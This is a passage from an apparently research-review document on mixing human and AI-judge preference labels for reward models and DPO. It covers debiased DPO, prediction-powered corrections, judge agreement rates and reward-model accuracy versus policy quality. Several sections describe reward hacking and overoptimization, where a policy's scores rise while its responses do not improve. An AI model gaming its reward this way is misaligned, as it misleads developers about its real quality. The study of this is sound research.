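Banerjee and colleagues advise developers to commit to a single source. Mallen and Belrose (2024) found in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* that the best choice depends on the budget. They trained Llama-3 8B on yes-or-no classification tasks. They priced correct labels at a notional $1 each and weak labels, which came from a much smaller model, at $0.10. They trained on the weak labels first, then on the correct ones. The table gives the accuracy of the best mix at each budget, averaged over three tasks.

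| Budget | $17 | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 70% | 77% | 82% | 87% |
| Correct labels as a share of all labels | 0% | 0% | 10% | 70% | 100% |

At low budgets, it was best to buy only weak labels, because even those were too few for training to level off. At high budgets, correct labels alone were enough. Mixing worked best in between, where more weak labels added little but the developer could not yet afford enough correct ones. At $257, the best mix spent about half the money on correct labels, which made up only a tenth of all the labels. Accuracy varied by 1 to 3 points between runs, so the best shares are approximate.

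These tasks have definite right answers, and the $0.10 price excludes the 8,000 correct labels used to train the weak labeler. The pattern still suggests where to look for a benefit in preference data. In Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness experiments, synthetic data levels off at a few hundred dollars, and human data alone becomes competitive somewhere between $1,000 and $13,000. The most promising budgets for a mixture lie between those points, but the researchers tested none there. A $2,000 budget, for example, could buy 29,400 synthetic pairs for $300 and 1,300 human pairs for $1,700, a human share of about 4%. They also mixed the sources in a single training run rather than using one after the other.

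The range in which mixing helps may differ for other models. Mallen and Belrose found that mixing helped less when the weak labels were better. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 256 or 1,024 correct examples did not reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew but did bring out most of what the 70B version knew. A larger model might therefore need fewer human labels before the synthetic ones stop being useful. Banerjee and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and generated their synthetic data with an 8B model. They caution that a stronger generator could raise the synthetic plateau or change its cost.

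The evidence from Banerjee and colleagues supports the narrower advice that a developer who already has about 10,000 human pairs should not assume that adding cheap synthetic pairs from a different distribution will help. It does not rule out buying a small number of human labels to correct or guide a judge, as in RLTHF and Skywork-Reward-V2. Banerjee and colleagues also propose testing small amounts of targeted human data.

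Liu and colleagues recommend splitting the budget between human-verified pairs and labels from a language model guided by similar human-labeled examples in its prompt. They found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to their starting data brought almost no improvement, so money for more cheap data would have been wasted without curation. Their worked example assumes a $50,000 budget and prices of $0.50 per human-verified pair, $0.05 per guided label, and $0.01 per automatically filtered pair. It spends $25,000 on 50,000 human-verified pairs and $25,000 on 500,000 guided labels, for a human share of 9%. The example also includes several million automatically filtered pairs, but the first two purchases already use up the budget, and each million filtered pairs would cost another $10,000.

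## Does the training method change what each human label is worth?

When human and judge labels are pooled, the human labels correct a consistently wrong judge only if they make up a large enough share of the data. But when people label a pair that the judge has also labeled, they reveal how far the judge is off. That information applies to every similar pair, including those no person has seen, and several recent training methods use it.

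### Subtracting the judge's bias

In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia and colleagues call their method debiased DPO. It needs N pairs with judge labels and n pairs with both a judge label and a human label. The training loss is

average over the N pairs of ℓ(judge label) − average over the n pairs of w × [ℓ(judge label) − ℓ(human label)],

where ℓ is the DPO loss. The part before the minus sign is ordinary training on judge labels. The part after it estimates how much the loss changes when judge labels replace human ones, and subtracting it removes that error on average. The weight w matters only if different models wrote the responses in the two sets. It is the probability that the model behind the judge-labeled pairs would write the two responses, divided by the probability that the model behind the human-labeled pairs would.

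Suppose the policy treats a group of 10,000 pairs alike. People prefer response A on 70% of them, but the judge picks A on 20%. People label 500 of the pairs and pick A on 70% of those, while the judge picks A on 21%, so the judge's estimated bias is −49 points. Subtracting this from 20% gives a corrected preference of 69%. Pooling the 500 human labels with the judge's labels on the other 9,500 pairs gives about 22%, and people would have to label more than 60% of the group for pooling to favor A.

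Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, apply the same correction to image generators and show that it amounts to changing the labels on the human-labeled pairs. If 1 means that A is better and 0 that B is better, the new label is

judge label + k × (human label − judge label),

where k is the total number of pairs divided by the number of human-labeled ones. With a human share of 25%, k is 4. A pair on which people and the judge agree keeps its label, but if the judge chose B and a person chose A, the label becomes 4 instead of 1. RLTHF's repetition of human labels gives extra weight to all of them, whereas this correction amplifies only the disagreements.

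Labels outside the range from 0 to 1 can let the policy lower its loss without limit. When a person overrules the judge, the loss on the judge's label is subtracted, so the total keeps falling as the policy makes that label less probable. A large model trained for long enough could lower its loss this way by memorizing a few pairs instead of learning the judge's general error. The risk grows as the human share falls, because k rises, reaching 83 at a share of 1.2%.

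### When judge labels reduce noise

The correction comes from prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as combining a small labeled sample with predictions on a large unlabeled one. To estimate how often people prefer one chatbot to another, for example, one can average a judge's verdicts on 10,000 comparisons and subtract its average error on 500 that people have checked. *ABC-Align* writes the corresponding training losses as

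human loss on the n pairs + λ × (judge loss on the N pairs − judge loss on the n pairs).

Setting λ to 0 removes the judge's contribution, and setting it to 1 gives debiased DPO with w = 1. If both sets are random samples of the same kind of pair, the difference in parentheses averages to zero no matter how biased the judge is. The choice of λ therefore affects only the noise, and a refinement called PPI++ tunes λ to keep the noise low.

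In the example above, λ = 1 is a poor choice if the judge's labels do not predict which pairs people decide in favor of A. The 500 human labels alone would estimate the preference with a standard error of 2.0 points. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.7 points because it adds the judge's random variation on those 500 pairs to the human variation. The correction is far better than pooling, but using only the human labels would be better than either.

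### The error bound

Xia and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much reward the debiased policy loses compared with the best possible one. It is proportional to

√(v/N) + √(vd/n) + √d × (error in w),

where v measures how complex the set of possible policies is and d is the rate at which the judge disagrees with people. At d = 0.2, the human term for 2,000 human labels is √(0.2v/2,000) = √(v/10,000), which equals the term for 10,000 human labels without a judge.

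The judge term reduces this advantage unless N is large. With v = 1 and no error in w, 2,000 human labels alone give a bound of 0.022. Adding 10,000 judge labels lowers it only to 0.020, while adding 100,000 lowers it to 0.013. The human term falls below the judge term once n exceeds dN, so at d = 0.2, additional human labels bring smaller and smaller improvements once there are more than a fifth as many human labels as judge labels.

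The bound is an upper limit that omits constants, and the constants matter here. In a group of pairs that the policy cannot yet tell apart, where people prefer A on half of them, a human label has a variance of 0.25. If the judge errs equally often in both directions, the difference between its label and the human one has a variance of d, or 0.2. With unlimited judge labels, 2,000 human labels are then worth 2,500, not 10,000. Tuning λ to 0.6 raises this to 3,125. A fivefold saving would require a judge that disagreed with people on only about 5% of pairs, although people disagree with each other on about a quarter.

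The saving also shrinks as training succeeds. Once the policy predicts people's preferences correctly, the only noise left in a human label comes from the individual annotator, and the judge cannot predict that noise.

### Experiments with debiased DPO

In their main experiments, Xia and colleagues took a dataset with labels they treated as correct, flipped 40% of them at random to imitate a judge, and restored the correct labels on 20% of the pairs. They tested no other human share in those experiments, so the results give one point on a curve. The last two rows of the table come from a separate experiment where a small language model was the judge and a large one stood in for people. Temperature controls how random the policy's responses are.

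| Task | Temperature | Pooled DPO | Debiased DPO | All labels correct | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | – | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
| Summarization | 0.1 | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Summarization | 1.0 | 45.5% | 63.9% | 62.1% | 111% |
| Dialogue | 0.1 | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue | 0.7 | 59.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 102% |
| Dialogue, small model as judge | 0.1 | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |
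| Dialogue, small model as judge | 0.7 | 74.5% | 79.8% | 84.5% | 53% |

The last column shows how much of the distance the method closed between pooled training and fully correct labels. The recovered gap instead starts from judge-only training.

The method targets systematic bias, but random flips only add noise. The small judge is a better test because its errors are likely to follow patterns. It agreed with the large model on 62% of pairs, about the same rate as in the flipping experiments, but debiased DPO closed less of the gap. The large model supplied both the labels that counted as human and the final evaluation, so these two rows contain no human judgments. GPT-4o mini supplied the "human" labels for sentiment, while the summarization and dialogue experiments with flipped labels used annotations from people.

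The main comparisons also lack a run that trains on the correct 20% alone. At a flip rate of 40%, a judge label on a near-even pair is worth 4% of a correct one, and the whole pooled dataset is worth as much as a set of correct labels about 13% its size. The correct 20% is larger than that, so training on it alone might also have beaten pooling. It would also avoid the way pooling shrinks the learned preferences toward 0.5, which matters for a policy. The experiments therefore show that pooling made poor use of the correct labels, but they don't show that the judge labels added anything.

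### Debiasing without Bradley–Terry scores

Xia and colleagues' companion method, DIPO, corrects the judge's estimate of the policy's win rate instead of the DPO loss. It builds on identity preference optimization (IPO), which trains a policy to beat a reference model and does not assume preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. During training, the policy writes new responses, and the judge estimates how often they beat the reference model's. DIPO then subtracts the judge's average error on the human-labeled pairs, weighting the average toward responses the current policy is likely to write. In theory, no regular estimator has lower variance when judge labels are plentiful and the judge's preferences approach people's.

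DIPO's gains were smaller than those of debiased DPO. On summarization at low temperature, pooled IPO had a win rate of 66.2%, DIPO 71.7% and training on correct labels 85.3%. A variant of DIPO that adds a second estimate from the human-labeled pairs alone reached 77.6%. This suggests that DIPO gave human labels too little weight, but the added estimate also roughly doubles the reward relative to the penalty for leaving the reference model. Unless the researchers rescaled that penalty, weaker regularization could explain some of the gain. Qwen3-1.7B provided both the "human" labels and the evaluation.

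Even without a correction, the choice of loss can change how much imperfect labels harm a policy. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained policies on HH-RLHF with labels from a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. In a small human evaluation, IPO with these labels beat IPO with 50,000 original labels in 76.2% of comparisons, while DPO did worse with the classifier's labels than with the original ones.

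### More judge labels for the same human labels

Pham and colleagues include the human-only run that is missing from the debiased DPO experiments. They used 5,000 image pairs from a filtered human-preference dataset, kept the human labels on 1,250, and had a vision-language model label the rest. The following results for two image generators use PickScore, an automatic measure of image quality trained on human preferences.

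| Labels used | SD1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 25% human, no judge labels | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 25% human, pooled with judge labels | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 25% human, debiased | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 100% human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

The debiased runs beat human-only training on the same human labels and matched training on four times as many. Scores varied by only about 0.01 across 15 test runs with different random seeds, so evaluation noise does not explain the gain.

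Information from the judge may not explain all of it either. When Pham and colleagues replaced the vision-language model with CLIP, which agreed with people on only about half of the pairs, the debiased SD1.5 model still scored 21.90. The amplified labels may have led to larger updates. SDXL fits the theory better, because its score with CLIP fell to 22.57, the same as with human labels alone.

In another experiment, they kept the number of human labels at about 1,200 and added judge labels, which reduced the human share from 24% to 1.2%. The table gives PickScores for SD1.5.

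| Judge-labeled pairs | Human share | Pooled | Debiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 | 24% | 21.71 | 21.91 |
| 8,800 | 12% | 21.82 | 21.92 |
| 38,800 | 3% | 21.70 | 21.96 |
| 98,800 | 1.2% | 21.69 | 21.89 |

Pooled training did best with 8,800 judge labels and got worse with more. Debiased training avoided that harm but gained almost nothing from 95,000 more judge labels. The theory predicts this, because judge labels cannot reduce the error that comes from having few human labels.

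More human labels should have reduced that error, but the debiased score went from 21.91 to 21.87 when Pham and colleagues kept the human share at 25% and expanded the dataset from 5,000 pairs to 100,000. They suggest that the larger datasets contain noisier preferences. Training length is another possible cause. If these runs used the same 1,000 steps as the main SD1.5 experiment, the model saw each pair about 26 times in the small dataset and about once in the large one.

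Random errors did more damage than the errors of the vision-language model used as a judge. The judge's labels matched human labels on about 80% of pairs. When Pham and colleagues replaced the judge's labels with human labels flipped at random 20% of the time, the debiased score fell from 21.91 to 21.72, slightly below human-only training. Systematic errors usually do more damage than random ones, but the judge's mistakes may have fallen on pairs that matter less to PickScore, which is itself a model.

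### Accepting some bias

Removing all of the judge's bias is not always worth the noise. *ABC-Align* adds a setting a for the strength of the correction. At a = 1 the correction is complete, and at a = 0 training relies entirely on the judge. If the judge's bias is B, the remaining bias is (1 − a)B. With unlimited judge labels, the best setting is

a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where S is the noise that remains in one human label after allowing for what the judge's label predicts. Rearranging the paper's formula for the resulting mean squared error gives

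S / (n + S/B²).

An unlimited supply of judge labels is therefore worth a fixed number of human labels, S/B². If that number is 1,000, the first 1,000 human labels halve the squared error, and halving it again takes another 2,000. If a better judge's labels are worth 10,000, the first 1,000 human labels reduce the squared error by only 9%. A better judge makes the addition curve start lower and flatter. A fully debiased method has a squared error of at least S/n even when the judge has no bias. This minimum disappears only if the judge's labels predict the human labels perfectly, which makes S zero.

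These formulas describe the error in a single training step, where n is the number of human-labeled pairs in the batch. They assume that B and S are known, but *ABC-Align* has to estimate them during training. In its simulation, the method settled near the best setting whether or not the judge was biased. With an unbiased judge, that setting was close to ignoring the human labels.

### Learning the weights

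Researchers can also use human labels to decide which other labels to trust. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) set aside a small, high-quality target set and use it to weight each training pair individually. They start with equal weights and train a reward model. They then calculate how a small change in each weight would have changed the loss on the target set, adjust the weights and repeat.

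The data came from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. The researchers compared training on 45,000 pairs with human votes, on 110,000 other pairs judged by Gemini 3 Flash, and on both together, a mix with a 29% human share. All the pairs came from the same collection, so the text did not differ systematically. With equal weights, human labels alone gave the lowest test loss, followed by the mix and then judge labels alone. With learned weights, the mix beat human labels alone. The weighting method therefore determined whether adding the same judge labels helped or hurt.

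The method behind this gain also used a target set of 3,000 or 6,796 pairs, depending on the domain. The equal-weight runs did not use those labels, so some of the gain may come from having more good labels.

Driss and colleagues controlled for this in a separate test. They started with 33,000 human-labeled Arena pairs and added science, mathematics and coding pairs in four amounts, from about 1,700 to 6,796, with labels from qualified annotators or automatic checks. At all four sizes, test loss was lower when they held out 250 of the added pairs to set weights for the other data than when they trained on everything. In this experiment, the 250 labels were more useful for weighting the other data than as training examples.

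Mallen and Belrose instead trained on the cheap labels first and the good ones afterward. Driss and colleagues prove that this order can leave a lasting error. In their linear model, the cheap labels are wrong on half of the possible inputs and there are too few good labels to learn from directly. Even with unlimited cheap labels, fine-tuning on the good labels cannot fully undo what the model learned from the wrong ones. Using the good labels to choose which cheap examples to train on can reduce the error to zero. The proof requires enough correctly labeled cheap examples to choose from, so this selection would not help with a judge that is wrong on every pair of some important kind.

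### Dividing a budget under a correction

*Labels or Preferences?* introduces PCAL, a method that optimizes the choice of labels and the estimator together. Every example starts with free machine-generated labels, and the budget can go toward true labels or toward cheaper comparisons, in which a person says which of two machine labels is closer to the truth. A small, fully labeled sample is used to set the probability of buying each type for a given example, so that the final estimate has the lowest variance possible within the budget. Some true labels are always necessary, but comparisons are worth buying only if they provide enough information for their price. PCAL estimates statistical quantities, such as the relationship between hedging and politeness in online requests, and does not train language models.

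A simpler version of this calculation applies to the corrected averages above. With d = 0.2, λ = 0.6 and human labels that cost 130 times as much as judge labels, the variance is lowest with about one human label for every nine judge labels. About 94% of the budget then goes to human labels, and the variance is 27% lower than if the whole budget went to them. Banerjee and colleagues divided the money in almost the same way in their 95/5 mixtures, which were largely unsuccessful, but they pooled the two sources without a correction. The sources also differed in their text, so a correction would have had to account for both that difference and the judge's bias.

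## Do reward model accuracy and policy quality level off at the same point?

Many of the experiments described so far measured only the reward model's accuracy or only the policy's quality. But either one can level off at a lower human share than the other.

### Lee and colleagues' two endpoints

In 2023, Lee and colleagues measured reward model accuracy and policy quality for all-human and judge-only training, with people evaluating the policies. For policy quality, the table gives win rates against the model before reinforcement learning, except for harmless dialogue, where it gives the share of responses that people rated harmless.

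| Task | Reward model accuracy, human labels | Reward model accuracy, judge labels | Policy result, human labels | Policy result, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 79.3% | 74.2% | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the judge-trained policy to the human-trained one 50% of the time on summarization and 52% on helpful dialogue. If results changed steadily between the endpoints, reward model accuracy would rise with the human-labeled share on all three tasks, while policy quality would stay almost flat on two and fall on the third.

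Human labels could still have modestly improved summarization. When a smaller judge supplied the labels, the win rate was 68% instead of 71% (p = 0.07). That p-value implies an uncertainty of about 3 points either way, so all-human training could have beaten judge-only training by as much as 5 points.

In a comparison of two judge prompts, the less accurate reward model produced the better policy. Labels from a short prompt agreed with people on 76.1% of pairs, and the reward model trained on them was 77.9% accurate. A detailed prompt with step-by-step reasoning raised agreement to 78.0%, but its reward model was 74.2% accurate. People preferred summaries from the detailed prompt's policy 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length.

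Lee and colleagues also trained a summarization reward model on human and judge labels together. The resulting policy had a win rate of 71%, compared with 74% for the policy from human labels alone in the same evaluation, and it won 48% of direct comparisons between the two. Neither difference was significant. After the adjustment for length, the win rates were 61% and 67%. Lee and colleagues report neither the ratio of the two kinds of labels nor the reward model's accuracy, so little can be inferred from this run about the shape of either curve. They suggest that using far more judge labels than human ones, or training on judge labels first, might work better.

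### When the policy levels off first

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example of policy quality leveling off early. They trained policies with 17 different reward models using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and averaged each policy's results over nine standard tests. On most of their reward model benchmark, a reward model must give its highest score to the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

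The starting model scored 54.1 on those tests, and a comparable model trained with DPO scored 60.3. The weakest reward models produced weaker policies, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO model, as long as they were well matched to the policy. The reward models differed in their base models, data and training settings, not in human share, so these results are not a replacement curve. RLTHF shows a milder version of the same pattern. Accuracy on Reddit summaries rose by 9 points, and the policy's win rate rose by 3.

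Accuracy can also rise on responses other than the policy's, because test pairs often come from other models. Reinforcement learning, however, uses the reward model to score the policy's own responses. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on the same prompts. They varied the share of prompts whose training pairs contained the policy's own responses from 0% to 100%, and used other models' responses from UltraFeedback for the rest. A strong reward model, ArmoRM, labeled the pairs in place of people, and its scores also served as the "true" reward.

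| Share of prompts with the policy's own responses | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on other models' responses | 76.2% | 75.4% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 63.0% |
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | 58.7% | 61.6% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 66.0% |
| Variance of scores on the policy's responses | 0.314 | 0.438 | 0.555 | 0.616 | 0.630 |

The reward model in the first column looks best on an ordinary test set. But reward models that did well on other models' responses but badly on the policy's tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy's scores rise without its responses getting better. Having humans label more of an existing dataset could likewise raise measured accuracy without helping the policy.

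Malik and colleagues found that policies did much worse when the reward model and the policy started from different base models, or when the reward model's training prompts came from a different source than the PPO prompts. In these cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy.

The mismatch can also grow during training, because the policy's responses change. Lee and colleagues tried to avoid this by having a small judge score each response directly during reinforcement learning. The resulting policy had a 74% win rate, compared with 68% for a policy trained with a reward model that had learned from the labels of a judge of the same size. The direct scores may also have helped by preserving information that the reward model lost.

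Accuracy is still informative, especially for best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way with N = 16 and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and performance on other tests. Those models varied widely, while the models on a replacement curve may be much more alike. If their accuracies varied only a quarter as much and the scatter around the trend stayed the same, the correlation would fall to about 0.4. Reward models trained with the same recipe would probably scatter less, so the correlation could be higher than that.

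Other results are mixed. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of only 0.03 to 0.37 between scores on three benchmarks and policy quality after PPO. In four small simulated control tasks, *ResponseRank* (2025) found that more accurate reward models generally led to better policies, although many differences were within the confidence intervals. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) found that language models trained with moderately accurate reward models performed best.

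### When accuracy levels off first

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the difference. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow if the reward model gives similar scores to the responses the policy is likely to write, however well it ranks them. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement scales inversely with the cube root of the variance of the scores, so reducing the variance to an eighth doubles the bound.

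To test this, they compressed the differences between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The resulting reward model was perfectly accurate but had a variance of only 0.111, and the policy improved more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models. After one pass through the prompts, improvement in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. These correlations come from only six reward models, and the artificial one strongly influences them. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rise together, so their effects are hard to separate.

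Random label errors shrink the differences between the reward model's scores. Halving every score has the same effect on the ideal policy as doubling the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so replacing noisy judge labels with human ones could change the policy while accuracy stays level. Rescaling the scores or adjusting the penalty would remove this effect if all the differences had shrunk equally.

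Errors on rare responses can also harm the policy much more than they reduce the reward model's accuracy. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses whose true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, which puts the worst response slightly above the best. Suppose the policy produces each of the first two responses 49% of the time and the worst one 2% of the time. The reward model then ranks 92% of pairs of different responses correctly, but best-of-N sampling gives the following results.

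| Responses generated (N) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true quality of the response kept | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

With 4 responses, the reward model usually picks the best one. With 64, the worst response usually appears at least once, and the reward model picks it. Correcting that response's score with human labels would add less than 8 points of accuracy but raise quality with 64 responses from 0.54 to 0.90. If the worst response were ten times rarer, correcting its score would add less than 1 point of accuracy, and it would take about 640 responses to reduce quality by the same amount.

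Researchers call this decline overoptimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how it depends on the number of preference pairs. In a simplified model, they prove that the gain in true quality cannot exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread in quality between responses, K measures how far the policy may move from its starting point, M is the number of pairs, and p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. If K is the smaller term, more pairs do not raise the limit. If the other term is smaller, moving the policy further does not raise it and risks overoptimization. A policy curve can therefore level off because the developer optimized too little, even though the extra labels would have supported more optimization.

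Their experiments used 600 to 300,000 pairs, labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and found the N that gave the highest true reward at each dataset size. For the smallest reward model, a curve proportional to √log M plus a constant, where M is the number of pairs, explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than for the exact formula. On the fitted √log M curve, increasing the dataset from 600 to 6,000 pairs provides 41% of the total gain, and increasing it from 6,000 to 60,000 provides 36%. The curve keeps rising, but each further gain requires many more pairs.

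This law can be combined with the earlier calculation for a judge that makes random errors on 25% of pairs. If the label noise only reduces the effective number of pairs, the policy recovers 0.59 of the gap at a human share of 0.5, almost the same as the 0.58 calculated for accuracy. The two curves would then have nearly the same shape, provided the developer found the best amount of optimization each time. Aouad and colleagues could find it because they had access to the true reward, which a developer lacks.

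*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that overoptimization also occurs in DPO and similar methods, sometimes before the model has seen all the data once. It also reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows overoptimization, although the gains shrink with each repetition. A dose–response curve based on labels collected before training would not show the value of collecting some of them later.

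### When the evaluator shares the judge's preferences

Win rates can also mislead if the language model that evaluates the policies shares the training judge's preferences. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of policies, each on data from a different language model, then had both models compare the policies. Their leakage score is the average percentage by which a policy's win rate from the model that supplied its data exceeds its mean win rate from both models. If that mean is 50%, a score of 10% corresponds to win rates of 55% from the model that supplied the data and 45% from the other.

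The score was 23.6% when Mistral 7B was trained to imitate responses from GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5, and 5.2% when it was trained with DPO on pairs that the same two models had only labeled. The lower score still corresponds to win rates of 52.6% and 47.4%, a 5-point difference that is larger than the gap between human and judge labels on two of Lee and colleagues' tasks.

Li and colleagues also varied the share of synthetic responses in a dataset of 30,000 examples, using human-written responses for the rest. Leakage rose with the synthetic share, and they found no clear threshold below which it disappeared. This test used imitation rather than DPO, but a similar trend in judge labels would distort a replacement curve.

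Suppose the true win rate rises from 50% at a human share of 0 to 54% at 0.5, then stays level. If the evaluator's bias adds 3 points to the judge-only policy's win rate and shrinks linearly to zero at a share of 1, the measured win rates are 53%, 55.5% and 54% at shares of 0, 0.5 and 1. A researcher would wrongly conclude that raising the human share from 0.5 to 1 made the policy worse.

Using a less closely related evaluator reduces leakage. In the imitation experiments, leakage fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the evaluators were other models from the same series, and to 2.8% when they were from a different series by the same developers. Leakage also depends on the particular models. Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, it was close to zero even when each evaluated policies trained on its own responses.

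Human evaluation avoids this bias but has others. The summaries from Lee and colleagues' two trained policies averaged 161 and 164 characters, compared with 132 for the starting model. Adjusting for length reduced the win rate from 73% to 61% for the human-trained policy and from 71% to 59% for the judge-trained one. A language model also helped choose which saved version of each policy people evaluated, so its preferences may have influenced the results.

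### What a saturation claim should report

Researchers who claim that further human labels do not improve the policy should report both reward model accuracy and policy quality at every human share they test, including 0 and 1. They should measure accuracy against human labels on the policy's own responses, before and after training. An existing test set can only supplement these measurements.

Researchers should also train each policy with several amounts of optimization and report how far it moved from the starting model. A single fixed penalty on that movement could hide the benefit of better labels, or create an apparent benefit when only the scale of the reward scores has changed. If they pick the best version of each policy, they should evaluate it on prompts they didn't use to pick it.

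Researchers should use the same final evaluator at every human share, either people or a language model unrelated to the judge. If the evaluator is a language model, they can check whether its bias changes with the share by collecting human verdicts on a sample from several shares. They should also report response lengths, since longer responses can win for reasons unrelated to the labels.

If human evaluation of every share is too expensive, the most useful comparison is between the policy trained only on human labels and the one trained on the mix at the claimed saturation point. About 2,400 independent comparisons would estimate the win rate to within 2 percentage points, not counting variation between training runs. At Lee and colleagues' estimate of $0.67 per human label, that would cost about $1,600.

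## Why do the curves differ across tasks, and how far do they carry over?

Human labels stop helping at different points in different experiments. On three of Ashok and May's four question-answering datasets, nearly all of the gain came from the first 10% of human examples, whereas Banerjee and colleagues' Qwen model was still improving at summarization between 8,000 and 10,000 human pairs. Some of this variation comes from differences in training method and in the text of the examples. The rest could come from the judge, the annotators or the model being trained. None of the experiments changes just one of these while varying the human share, so most of the evidence about them comes from studies in which judges and people labeled the same items.

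### How often the judge agrees with people

The judge's agreement with human labels sets the left end of a replacement curve. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured this agreement for ten judges on 1,000 test pairs from each of three tasks. Each judge either chose the better response, with the pair shown in both orders, or scored each response. The table shows five of the judges.

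| Judge | Summarization, choosing | Summarization, scoring | Helpfulness, choosing | Helpfulness, scoring | Harmlessness, choosing | Harmlessness, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 72.8% | 79.3% | 68.1% | 74.3% | 60.3% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4 | 72.9% | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.8% | 55.6% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2-72B | 71.4% | 75.0% | 71.2% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.4% | 74.9% | 66.7% | 70.7% | 67.4% | 72.7% |
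| Qwen2-7B | 65.7% | 67.3% | 66.4% | 72.1% | 61.4% | 61.9% |

Each figure is uncertain by about 3 points either way, but the main effect is much larger. Harmlessness is Llama-3.1-405B's worst task when it chooses between two responses and its best when it scores them. With the same judge and the same pairs, a replacement curve for harmlessness could therefore start at 60% or 82% correct labels, and a researcher could conclude that the task badly needs human labels or barely needs them.

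The choice of judge also matters more on some tasks than on others. With scores, the ten judges' agreement with people ranged from 61% to 79% on summarization but from 68% to 74% on helpfulness.

Averages over a mixed dataset can hide even larger differences. In *HRLAIF*, GPT-3.5 matched human labels on 78% of pairs from open-ended questions, 56% from mathematics and 48% from multiple-choice questions, which is about the rate expected by chance. It tended to choose detailed, well-styled answers whether or not they were correct. If human labels were always right, having humans relabel a random 10% of pairs would raise label accuracy by about 5 points on the multiple-choice questions and 2 points on the open-ended ones.

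Current models are much better at mathematics than GPT-3.5, so the exact figures are out of date, but the remedy in *HRLAIF* is still useful. *HRLAIF* gave GPT-3.5 the correct final answers and had it check which responses reached them, which raised accuracy to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple choice. Each prompt had nine responses, so if four were correct, one known answer would be enough to label 20 of the 36 possible pairs. On tasks like these, paying people for answers may be a better use of money than paying them for preference labels.

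The effect on the policy is less certain because the evaluation had only 240 prompts. After training on GPT-3.5's unaided labels, the share of responses that people found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points, or 11 responses. With the improved labeling, which also included extra data on harmful prompts, it rose by 2.08 points, or 5 responses.

A newer or larger judge does not necessarily agree with people more often. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compares 54 judges with human ratings. Llama-3-70B had the highest correlation (0.880), ahead of models that included GPT-4.5 (0.874), GPT-4.1 (0.862) and Llama-3.1-405B (0.862). These scores are so close that the best judges may have reached a limit set by disagreement among the human raters.

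### How much people agree with each other

If people who agree with each other 73% of the time are each right about 84% of the time, as independent errors imply, a judge that is right with probability q agrees with a single human label at a rate of

0.84q + 0.16(1 − q).

This exceeds 73% only if q exceeds 84%. A judge that agrees with people more often than they agree with each other is therefore more accurate than a single annotator, so random relabeling would lower label accuracy. Llama-3.1-405B's 79.3% agreement on summarization corresponds to an accuracy of about 93% by this formula.

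Human labels could still help such a judge because their random errors average out over many similar pairs, while the judge's 7% of errors may all be of one kind.

Many studies of specialist fields report agreement as Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

κ corrects the agreement rate between annotators for chance. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. The correction can be large. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), people marked whether an AI agent's message left out information that the task required. Two annotators agreed 75.8% of the time, but they marked only 16.5% of messages as leaving something out, so chance alone would produce agreement of about 72%, and κ was 0.12.

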